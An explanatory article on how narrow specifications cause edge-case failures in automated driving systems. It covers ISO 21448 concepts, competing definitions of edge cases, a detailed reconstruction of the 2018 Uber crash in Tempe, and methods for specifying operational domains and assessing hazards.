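# Narrow specification and edge-case failure in safety-critical autonomous systems

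## What a narrow specification is and how it causes failures

An autonomous system is a machine that acts for long stretches without a person in control. Its specification defines which situations it must handle and how. Part of the specification is in documents, and the rest is in the software, in the rules engineers wrote and the object categories in the training data. A specification is narrow when it leaves out situations the system will meet in use, or gives them an unsafe response. Each such omission is a specification gap. A system with a gap can cause harm even when every component works as designed, so more reliable parts or a backup computer will do little to prevent such harm.

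Most of the public evidence comes from automated driving systems (ADSs) in road vehicles. An ADS is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated limits, while it is active. These limits are its operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed it.

### From sensor to brake

An ADS repeats a chain of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software picks out objects and classifies each one as, for example, a car, cyclist or pedestrian. Path prediction estimates where each object will go next. A planner chooses a course and speed that keep clear of the predicted paths, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024)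 divide difficult cases into those that belong to perception and those that belong to prediction, planning and control.

Every link depends on assumptions about what the world contains. Sensing depends on the things that matter showing up in the data. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of a light haze that is unremarkable to a person but makes perception fail. Classification depends on the list of classes being complete and the training examples showing each class in all its usual forms. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman) describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

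Path prediction assumes that each class of object moves in characteristic ways. If the software treats marked crossings as the only places where people cross, it may predict that someone stepping off the kerb elsewhere will continue along the pavement, and the planner will find no conflict with that path.

Planning assumes rules that fit the context, and a single detail can change the context. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In another, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the vehicle should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The difficulty is in how people, poles and stop signs are combined, since any adequate training set contains all three. Braking also depends on an assumption about grip, which can be wrong if spilled oil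 or sand makes a dry road slippery.

Errors early in the chain affect the later stages. A planner works from the objects and predicted paths it receives, so if a predicted path is wrong, the planner can produce a dangerous plan even when it works correctly. Some newer systems replace much of the chain with a single "end-to-end" model that learns to drive from recorded data. This removes many of the written rules, but assumptions remain in the choice of data, where they aren't written down and can't be read directly.

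### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Engineers distinguish this sort of failure from a component fault, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the two in different standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, for which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* gives the example of a damaged camera sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in a vehicle without such faults. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and its central term is "functional insufficiency".

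ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range, that has the same effect. Either kind has an effect only when some feature of a situation, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's recognition was already weak, and the triggering condition is whatever led it to mistake that sign on that road for a vehicle.

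Harm may require several insufficiencies at once. ISO describes a highway assistant that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. In this example, a crash happens only if one condition sends the car along a wrong path, another makes the camera miss the driver's inattention, and the driver is inattentive at that moment. Explaining the crash by the driver's inattention alone would leave out the other two causes.

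ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning ordinary design errors. It keeps them separate because engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. This kind of check compares the vehicle with its specification, so a vehicle that correctly implements a bad specification will pass.

The line between specification and performance is less clear when software learns from data. ISO's examples class misclassification by an algorithm as a performance problem, and the yellow-clothing failure could be classed the same way. But the training data also determined what counted as a person in that system, which is a specifier's job, even if nobody wrote a requirement about clothing. ISO leans towards a broad reading of "specification" that includes requirements derived from later analyses, which many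 organisations would not call a specification. The broad reading is safer for anyone looking for gaps, because it means inspecting the training data too.

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios, which describe how a traffic situation unfolds over time, into four areas. The table below follows the numbering in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) and adds everyday examples.

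| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1. The car ahead brakes for a red light on a dry day, and the vehicle stops behind it. | Area 2. Low evening sun shines into the camera, and the developer knows that the system then misses some traffic lights. |
| Unknown | Area 4. A van passes with a sofa strapped to its roof. Nobody thought of this case, and the system treats the van correctly. | Area 3. A child in a yellow raincoat steps into the road, and nobody has yet found out that the system misses people in yellow. |

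The areas describe a particular system at a particular time. When a test team discovers the raincoat problem, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Once engineers have corrected the system and shown that the correction works, the scenario moves to Area 1. Patel and colleagues say the goal of SOTIF work is to evaluate and reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Engineers can work through a list of Area 2 scenarios, but they must first discover those in Area 3.

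### Two kinds of narrowing

Narrowness can greatly reduce risk when a developer limits where a system operates. A shuttle that runs only by day, at low speed, on a fixed route never has to join a motorway at night. ISO therefore lists functional restrictions among the measures for improving safety.

The limit also has to be enforced in practice, though. ISO gives the example of a driver who switches on a highway function in town, where the vehicle fails to detect and react to a stop sign. The standard classes this as misuse by the driver, whether or not the vehicle has a location check that would have prevented it, but the classification does not prevent the failure. Weather limits are harder to enforce than road limits because weather changes during a trip. Koskinen and Barnard (2021), in slides for a European workshop on edge cases, imagine an ODD that includes light rain and excludes heavy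 rain. Heavy rain is not rare, and the vehicle needs a rain sensor, or some measure of noise in its other sensors, to detect it. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles (BSI, 2023) uses the term "current operational domain" for the conditions a system is experiencing in real time. Enforcing a limit means comparing the current domain with the ODD and acting on any mismatch before it causes harm.

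A developer can also limit what the system can represent or respond to. A vehicle whose software has no class for a horse and cart will still encounter one on the road, and the software will either assign it to another class or ignore it.

An exclusion can read the same on paper whether or not anything enforces it. Koskinen and Barnard mention an operational design domain (ODD) that permits automation only on empty roads, and remark drily that pedestrian-related edge cases "are then solved". That is true on a closed test track, but nobody can keep pedestrians off a public street, so there the same exclusion amounts to a decision not to handle them. For any exclusion, it helps to ask who or what will keep the vehicle and the excluded thing apart. A map boundary in the software can keep the vehicle off excluded roads, but there is seldom anything to stop other people from behaving in ways the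 ODD excludes.

Specification gaps come in at least five kinds:

- A missing case: the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it (an example from ISO).
- A category defined too narrowly: the learned category "person" leaves out people in bright yellow coats.
- Two rules that conflict: a student wears a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it, and, as Koopman asks, either the pedestrian rule or the stop-sign rule has to win.
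- A hazard detected but given too weak a response: cruise control registers the car ahead and follows it too closely, because its specified following distance is inadequate.
- A stated limit that nothing enforces: the manual reserves a function for highways, and the driver can switch it on in town.

The right remedy depends on the kind of narrow specification. More training images may widen a category, but they do not establish which of two rules takes priority or stop a driver from using a function in the wrong place.

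### "Edge case" and "corner case"

When an automated vehicle performs badly, its maker or supporters often call the situation an edge case, but the term has no agreed meaning. A European workshop organised by ARCADE (2021), a project on automated driving, noted that a German-American industry specification and a United Nations working group defined it differently, and called for continued work on terminology.

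Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention for the system to handle it reasonably and safely. The situation is rare only in a relative sense, because it will occur often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. The design process did not capture it, so it stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. They define a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A corner case is also an edge case only if the combination is infrequent and has some novel effect on the system.

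Other definitions depend on the number of parameters, the measurable quantities that describe a scenario. BSI's 2023 vocabulary, since replaced by a newer version, defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible parameter value and a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more. However, its note on edge cases describes a corner case as a combination of rare values, whereas its main definition requires only that the combination be rare. The icy road with low sun and heavy traffic meets the main definition but might not fit the note. Rahmani and colleagues report that Vater and co-authors make a similar distinction between one parameter and several, and add novelty as an alternative to rarity. Electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared, but they soon stopped being rare.

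A definition that counts parameters suits test engineers, who can vary a value and record the result. But a parameter exists only after somebody has thought to list it, so the definition fits badly with the completely unexpected events that Koopman, Kane and Black include, such as a unique road sign.

A third approach defines corner cases by the training data. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) call a new observation *x* with correct label *y* a corner case if and only if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where *P* is the distribution of the training data. This means the training set contains almost nothing like it. They distinguish a new object in an otherwise familiar scene from a shift that affects the whole image, such as fog. They object that older lists of examples record what people find difficult. One such list counts a traffic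 jam as an anomaly, although some commercial systems operate only in jams. They acknowledge that their definition also has limits. A child hidden behind parked cars is a well-known danger that calls for slower driving, but no single image shows it.

In a recent essay, Koopman similarly defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is objectively common. Koopman also claims that, unless the equipment was defective, any mistake by the vehicle shows by definition that it met an edge case. That is too broad. If an engineer set the following distance too short, the mistake is in a written requirement, and calling it a shortage of data would misdirect the investigation.

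Whether an incident counts as an edge case depends on the definition. Tech Brew (2026) reported that many robotaxi mishaps are not edge cases because the situations are relatively common, and cited the trouble Waymo's vehicles have had around school buses. Under Koopman's definition, the same buses are an edge case if the training data contained too few of them. These statements can both be true because the first is about how often buses appear on the road and the second is about how well the system's preparation covered them. Coverage matters more for finding gaps, since frequency affects how soon a gap will cause harm but does not show whether the gap exists.

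Designers can leave ordinary events out of a specification. People cross roads away from crossings every day, but the software in the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not account for this.

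## The 2018 Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system (ADS), which had been driving for about 19 minutes. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over when necessary. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) to the north.

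The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own recordings to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the automated driving system (ADS) reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the explanation has to come from what the software did with the data it had.

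### The timeline

The ADS labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already found it, and a goal based on its label. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", and it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and predicted a path as if the object had just appeared.

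In the table, each label and path stayed in force until the next change.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | Lidar detects a "new" object with no history or velocity |
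| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car | Label unchanged, so some history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Stationary after each switch, along the left lane when the label holds | Each switch discards the history |
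| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | Label unchanged, so some history |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | ADS plans to steer round the object on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Steering round is no longer possible; ADS registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
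| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Before the impact, the car was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, so its drop in speed had little or nothing to do with Herzberg.

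Based on the lane widths and positions the NTSB gives, Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.7 m/s. She therefore moved about 5 m sideways between the first detection and 2.5 seconds before impact, over the turn lanes and into the left through lane. Her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road. But the software had changed her label to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, so a tenth of a second later it was predicting her path from only the roughly 17 cm she had moved since the change.

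*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), a paper on tracing crashes to particular software modules, cites the crash report for the view that this loss of history ultimately caused the collision.

That claim is stronger than the NTSB's, which attributes the wrong prediction to the wrong label, the discarded history and the lack of any goal of crossing midblock (between junctions). The timeline supports the NTSB's broader explanation, part of which *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* leaves out. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history but still predicted travel along the left lane. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, and the small sideways movement in the history was apparently not enough to outweigh that goal.

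At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The ADS treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass to her right, but she was walking from left to right, so the planned path led to where she was about to walk. By 1.2 seconds she was in the lane, and the ADS raised an alarm. The alarm did not come from a correct prediction of her path, because the ADS now classified her as a bicycle and assumed that a bicycle in the lane would travel along it.

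Early accounts differ from the final report in some details. Fortune (2018), reporting the preliminary findings, listed the labels in the order unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and said the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report puts "vehicle" first and gives 1.2 seconds.

### Whether the car could detect pedestrians away from crossings

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system tracked her until the car hit her, but it never labeled her a pedestrian. Many accounts, including Dent's *Uber Self-driving Car Involved in Fatal Crash Couldn't Detect Jaywalkers*, wrongly blame the crash on an inability to detect jaywalkers, the American term for people who cross a road where the rules forbid it.

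Other accounts make a claim about labelling that comes from an NTSB document. McCausland, in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted the document's statement that the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the same claim. It was still circulating in 2026, when *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* reprinted a passage stating that the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

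The final report describes the design differently. The ADS did not assign an explicit goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from the person's observed velocity, as long as it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB adds in its analysis that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking.

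One sentence in the same report fits badly with this description. In it, the NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Read literally, this means her location prevented the correct label. But if the software could not label anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, it could never have used its method for predicting a pedestrian's midblock path. Elsewhere the NTSB says the label was wrong because identifying objects is difficult for any ADS.

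There are two plausible ways to reconcile these statements. The awkward sentence may combine two failures, with the system predicting the wrong path because it neglected jaywalking and choosing the wrong label for some other reason. Or the classifier may have used location as one clue among several, which would make it less likely to choose "pedestrian" away from a crosswalk but still able to. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from earlier in the investigation, contains nearly the same sentence and doesn't show which explanation is correct.

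The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If only the goal was missing, engineers could add one to the prediction software, but if the classifier depended on location, they would also have to change how it recognised people. There is firm evidence that the ADS detected Herzberg, mislabelled her throughout and did not by default allow for a pedestrian crossing midblock.

### The emergency rule

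Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, and a low limit makes the brakes come on gradually. A deceleration of 7 m/s² is 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

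When the ADS detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB found that the system alerted the operator at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact, and not at the start, as IEEE Spectrum reported.

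If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began a gradual slowdown. It would not brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises a simpler preliminary finding, that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control at all.

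A situation counted as an emergency because it already required more braking than the limits allowed. One second later, with the car closer and hardly slower, it would usually require even more. Hard braking could therefore help mainly when the hazard had moved or the first assessment had been wrong.

We can calculate how early the car had to start braking to stop within the limits. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s).

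- **Building up the braking.** At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s in that time and travels 19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.6 m.
- **Braking at the maximum.** From the remaining 15.0 m/s, the car needs another 15.0² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 m to stop.

The total is about 42 m, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. Braking therefore had to start about 2.1 seconds before impact, and the system recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds. At the 2.1-second mark, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. (The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is how long the car would take to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g.)

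The car might have avoided the collision without stopping fully, since slowing down might have given Herzberg time to walk clear. But removing the one-second delay would not have prevented a serious impact. If the ADS had begun braking within its limits at 1.2 seconds, the car would still have reached her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

The limits made a larger difference. The car had about 22 m left 1.2 seconds before impact, and braking at 0.92 g, it needed about 21 m to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

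### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to respond to pedestrians, but they shut down whenever Uber's ADS was active. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's command if both commanded braking.

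After the crash, Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded. It created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement by changing her walking speed and crossing angle, and assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated system detected her as a collision risk at 50 m, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did not respond, the car still avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

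Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, which is generous for a crash in which the difficulty was recognising a person at night. The car passed the 50 m mark about 2.5 seconds before impact, but recordings from two forward-facing cameras in the car show Herzberg only from about 2 seconds before impact. Volvo's system used a different camera, so the comparison is rough. The pedestrian function also had a stated upper speed of 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

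Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European vehicle safety programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that the standard system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, and the evidence justifies that caution.

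### Probable and contributing causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

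Three contributing causes concerned Uber:

- It had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.
- It supervised its operators ineffectively. It had cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.
- It lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew from two operators to one.

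The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

Visual Expert, which publishes human-factors analysis, criticizes this ranking. It finds it surprising that the agency blamed the operator after accepting the evidence about how badly people supervise automation. The objection has merit, because the NTSB writes that humans are "very poor at this task". A lapse of attention by some operator was foreseeable, even if nobody could predict when it would happen. The operator nevertheless bore most of the legal consequences. According to Visual Expert, she agreed to plead guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan, 2024, *What's my role?*), and the company settled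 with Herzberg's family out of court.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, after changing most of the rules that had contributed to the crash. Each car carried two people and drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

| Design feature | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No explicit goal | Crossing midblock is a possible goal |
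| Tracking history after a change of label | Discarded | Kept and used |
| Braking in an emergency | Suppressed for one second | Starts without suppression |
| Collision that braking cannot prevent | Alert and gradual slowdown | Emergency braking to reduce severity |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | Off while the ADS drives | On while the ADS drives |

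If the 7 m/s² limit stayed the same, the new jerk limit alone would shorten the braking distance at 44.6 mph from about 42 m to 32 m. To keep Volvo's system active, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority in which circumstances. These changes addressed the two problems that had led the companies to switch it off.

Uber also ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. The simulated car began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

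This check was necessary but limited. Uber ran it on the crash its engineers had most reason to study, so it reveals little about how the new software would handle other people crossing in other ways. The NTSB also notes that the software included further changes, so the result can't be credited to any single correction. The correct label suggests that recognition had improved as well as prediction. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions advances in detecting pedestrians and bicycles alongside the inclusion of "jaywalking as a variable". Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but this was at speeds up to 25 mph, well below the 45 mph of the earlier tests.

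### Whether this was a specification failure

The crash happened within the system's operational design domain (ODD). Uber allowed testing on urban roads, at night and at up to 45 mph, and it had mapped this route in advance. Pedestrians crossing between junctions were an ordinary part of that environment. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75% occur in darkness.

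Uber also had many chances to discover the omission. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they "routinely" met jaywalking pedestrians, although the analysis chapter of the same report uses the word "occasionally". Uber trained its operators for such encounters, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but left them out of the goals in its software.

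The main argument against calling this a specification failure is that the software misclassified the pedestrian before it failed to predict her path. Failing to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night is a performance insufficiency in ISO's terms. If the existing software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her movement, even though it couldn't assign pedestrians a goal of jaywalking.

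*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, also emphasizes perception. It attributes the crash largely to a poor trade-off between accuracy and speed, because the sensors gave conflicting readings about whether a pedestrian was there and the car did not resolve the conflict in time. The timeline only partly fits this account. No sensor produced the label "pedestrian", and after the first radar detection every recorded label came from lidar. But the paper is right that the car needed a way to act safely while its information was uncertain, and the lack of a rule for this was a gap in the specification.

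Uber's test programme had an unsafe response to jaywalkers, which is a specification gap just as a missing response would be. Uber assigned emergencies to one operator, who had to stay alert through long periods of uneventful driving. It gave her no warning when braking was suppressed and rarely checked whether she was watching. The NTSB partly supports the objection that the programme as a whole did have a response, since it expected an experimental system to have limitations and judged the danger by the safeguards around them.

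On balance, "specification failure" accurately describes the software's part in the crash, but does not fully describe the crash. Mislabelling Herzberg did not have to be fatal, because the sensors had recorded her moving steadily across 5 m of road, and an object moving that way is a hazard whether it is a person, a bicycle or something unknown. The software failed to use that movement because Uber had designed it to restart its prediction whenever the label changed.

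## Writing the specification and analysing it for missing cases

Uber's engineers could have found the missing case, a pedestrian crossing midblock, by analysing a written specification. A team writes the specification in a fixed order, then asks how each part could lead to harm. For example, the rule "yield to pedestrians at crosswalks" leaves out most of the situations in which a car hits someone on foot, even though most drivers would accept it as a fair summary of their duty and a programmer could implement it easily.

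### What to write down, and in what order

The developer defines the operational design domain (ODD) first, because every later step refers to it. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) arranges the ODD's contents as a tree with three main branches. Scenery includes lanes, surfaces, road edges, signs and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The developer works down the tree and marks what the ODD includes, excludes or allows under certain conditions, using measurable boundaries such as a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour rather than "light rain".

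The tree makes the team write something under headings it might otherwise have forgotten, such as road surface. It also helps with the crosswalk rule, because ISO defines a traffic agent as anyone who uses a road, including the sidewalk and adjacent spaces. A person crossing between junctions is therefore in the ODD unless the developer excludes them.

ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. Different paragraphs of the standard contradict each other on which is normally larger. In practice, the important conditions are those in the target domain but outside the ODD, because the vehicle will meet them and needs a fallback. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover every occurrence.

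The next step is to list the required behaviours. Hawkins, in *Defining operating scenarios*, quotes examples from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Two of them require the vehicle to yield to pedestrians at intersections and crosswalks, and to keep a safe distance from pedestrians at the side of the road. Only a catch-all such as "follow local and state driving laws" would cover someone crossing between junctions, away from a crosswalk. NHTSA calls these abilities necessary but "by no means sufficient". AVSC, an industry consortium, likewise treats a set of testable behaviours as a starting point for further assessment.

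The team then records each assumption about what other people will do. The standard for this is IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's (2022) overview of the draft, the standard lists common driving scenarios and the quantities that need a limit in each. For a pedestrian crossing ahead, these include the pedestrian's speed and how quickly they change direction. The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

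Choosing the number is difficult. Suppose a pedestrian 3 m from the car's path starts towards it and arrives *t* seconds later. The car travels at speed *v*, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It avoids the pedestrian if it can stop before the crossing point or get past first. At least one of these is always possible if the stopping distance, 0.5*v* + *v*²/14, is no longer than *vt*, the distance the car covers before the pedestrian arrives. This simplifies to *v* ≤ 14(*t* − 0.5). The table applies this limit to pedestrian speeds from IEEE's review of the literature.

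| Assumed pedestrian speed | What was measured | Time to reach the path | Highest safe car speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average at a crosswalk without signals | 2.0 s | 21 m/s (47 mph) |
| 1.8 m/s | Average jaywalker at an intersection | 1.7 s | 16 m/s (37 mph) |
| 4.6 m/s | Fastest jaywalker in the same study | 0.65 s | 2 m/s (5 mph) |
| 12.4 m/s | Fastest runner in the review | 0.24 s | None |

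The real limits are lower, since the calculation ignores the car's length and the time brakes take to reach full force. The car can still drive at normal city speeds if its developer assumes that pedestrians walk at an average pace, but it must crawl past every occupied pavement if the developer assumes the fastest jaywalker. Human drivers adjust to cues, such as a child running after a ball, and a specification can do the same by setting different limits for different cues. Someone still has to choose and justify the figures, whether the specification sets one limit or several.

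The IEEE overview also shows how a standard can have a gap. Its crossing scenario covers people "in or near the crosswalk zone" or entering a crosswalk, possibly against the signal. Its scenario for people beside the road covers those who stay on a path that does not meet the car's. Neither scenario covers a midblock crossing. IEEE warned that its list was not exhaustive. According to its *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment now adds scenarios and road users, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives step-by-step guidance on applying the assumptions. The working group still leaves errors of perception and prediction out of scope, so a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle can satisfy the standard.

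A record of an assumption is most useful when it gives the assumption's source, the software that depends on the assumption and the observation that would prove it wrong. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue for such records in *What's Really Different with AI?* because developers cannot foresee everything a vehicle will encounter, and so need a way to check and update their assumptions for as long as the vehicle is in service.

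The fourth item is a default for anything the software does not recognise. Uber's default was to treat such an object as stationary. A safer default is to assume that the object will keep moving as it has been and that it may be a person, although the vehicle will then brake more often for things like plastic bags.

Last, the team ranks the rules that can conflict. IEEE lists support for prioritising safety objectives as one attribute of a sound safety model. One simple method is to put the rules in a strict order, such as avoiding hitting people, then avoiding causing a rear-end crash, then staying in lane, then driving smoothly. The planner generates several possible manoeuvres and discards those that break the top rule, unless they all do. It then applies each lower rule in turn to the manoeuvres that remain. If someone steps into the road and the adjacent lane is empty, the car may leave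 its lane to avoid them.

A known weakness of ranking rules in strict order is that a tiny gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. A car might swerve across a solid line to reduce an already negligible chance of hitting a distant pedestrian. Designers can limit this by ignoring risks below a set threshold. They also need to find the conflicts between rules, and twenty rules make 190 pairs to check.

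### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes from ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. The analysts take a function, such as braking, and list the ways it could go wrong: no braking, too little, too late, or braking that nobody requested. They combine each malfunction with driving situations to get hazardous events. They then rate each event's severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the situation arises, and controllability is how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm, with C3 the hardest.

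The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding them. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total gives "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The analysts write a safety goal for every event that receives an ASIL.

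*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example close to the crosswalk rule. A car slowing at an urban junction produces unrequested drive force at 40 km/h while a vulnerable road user is crossing 33 m ahead. Experts rated the event E4, S3 and C1, which adds up to 8, or ASIL B. The C rating is low because the driver has roughly three seconds to brake. Without a driver, only the person crossing can still act, so a rating of C3, and with it ASIL D, becomes reasonable for the same event. Ratings copied from a conventional car can therefore be too low for a driverless one.

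HARA would reveal little about what the crosswalk rule leaves out, because it looks only for departures from the specification.

### Searching for insufficiencies and triggering conditions

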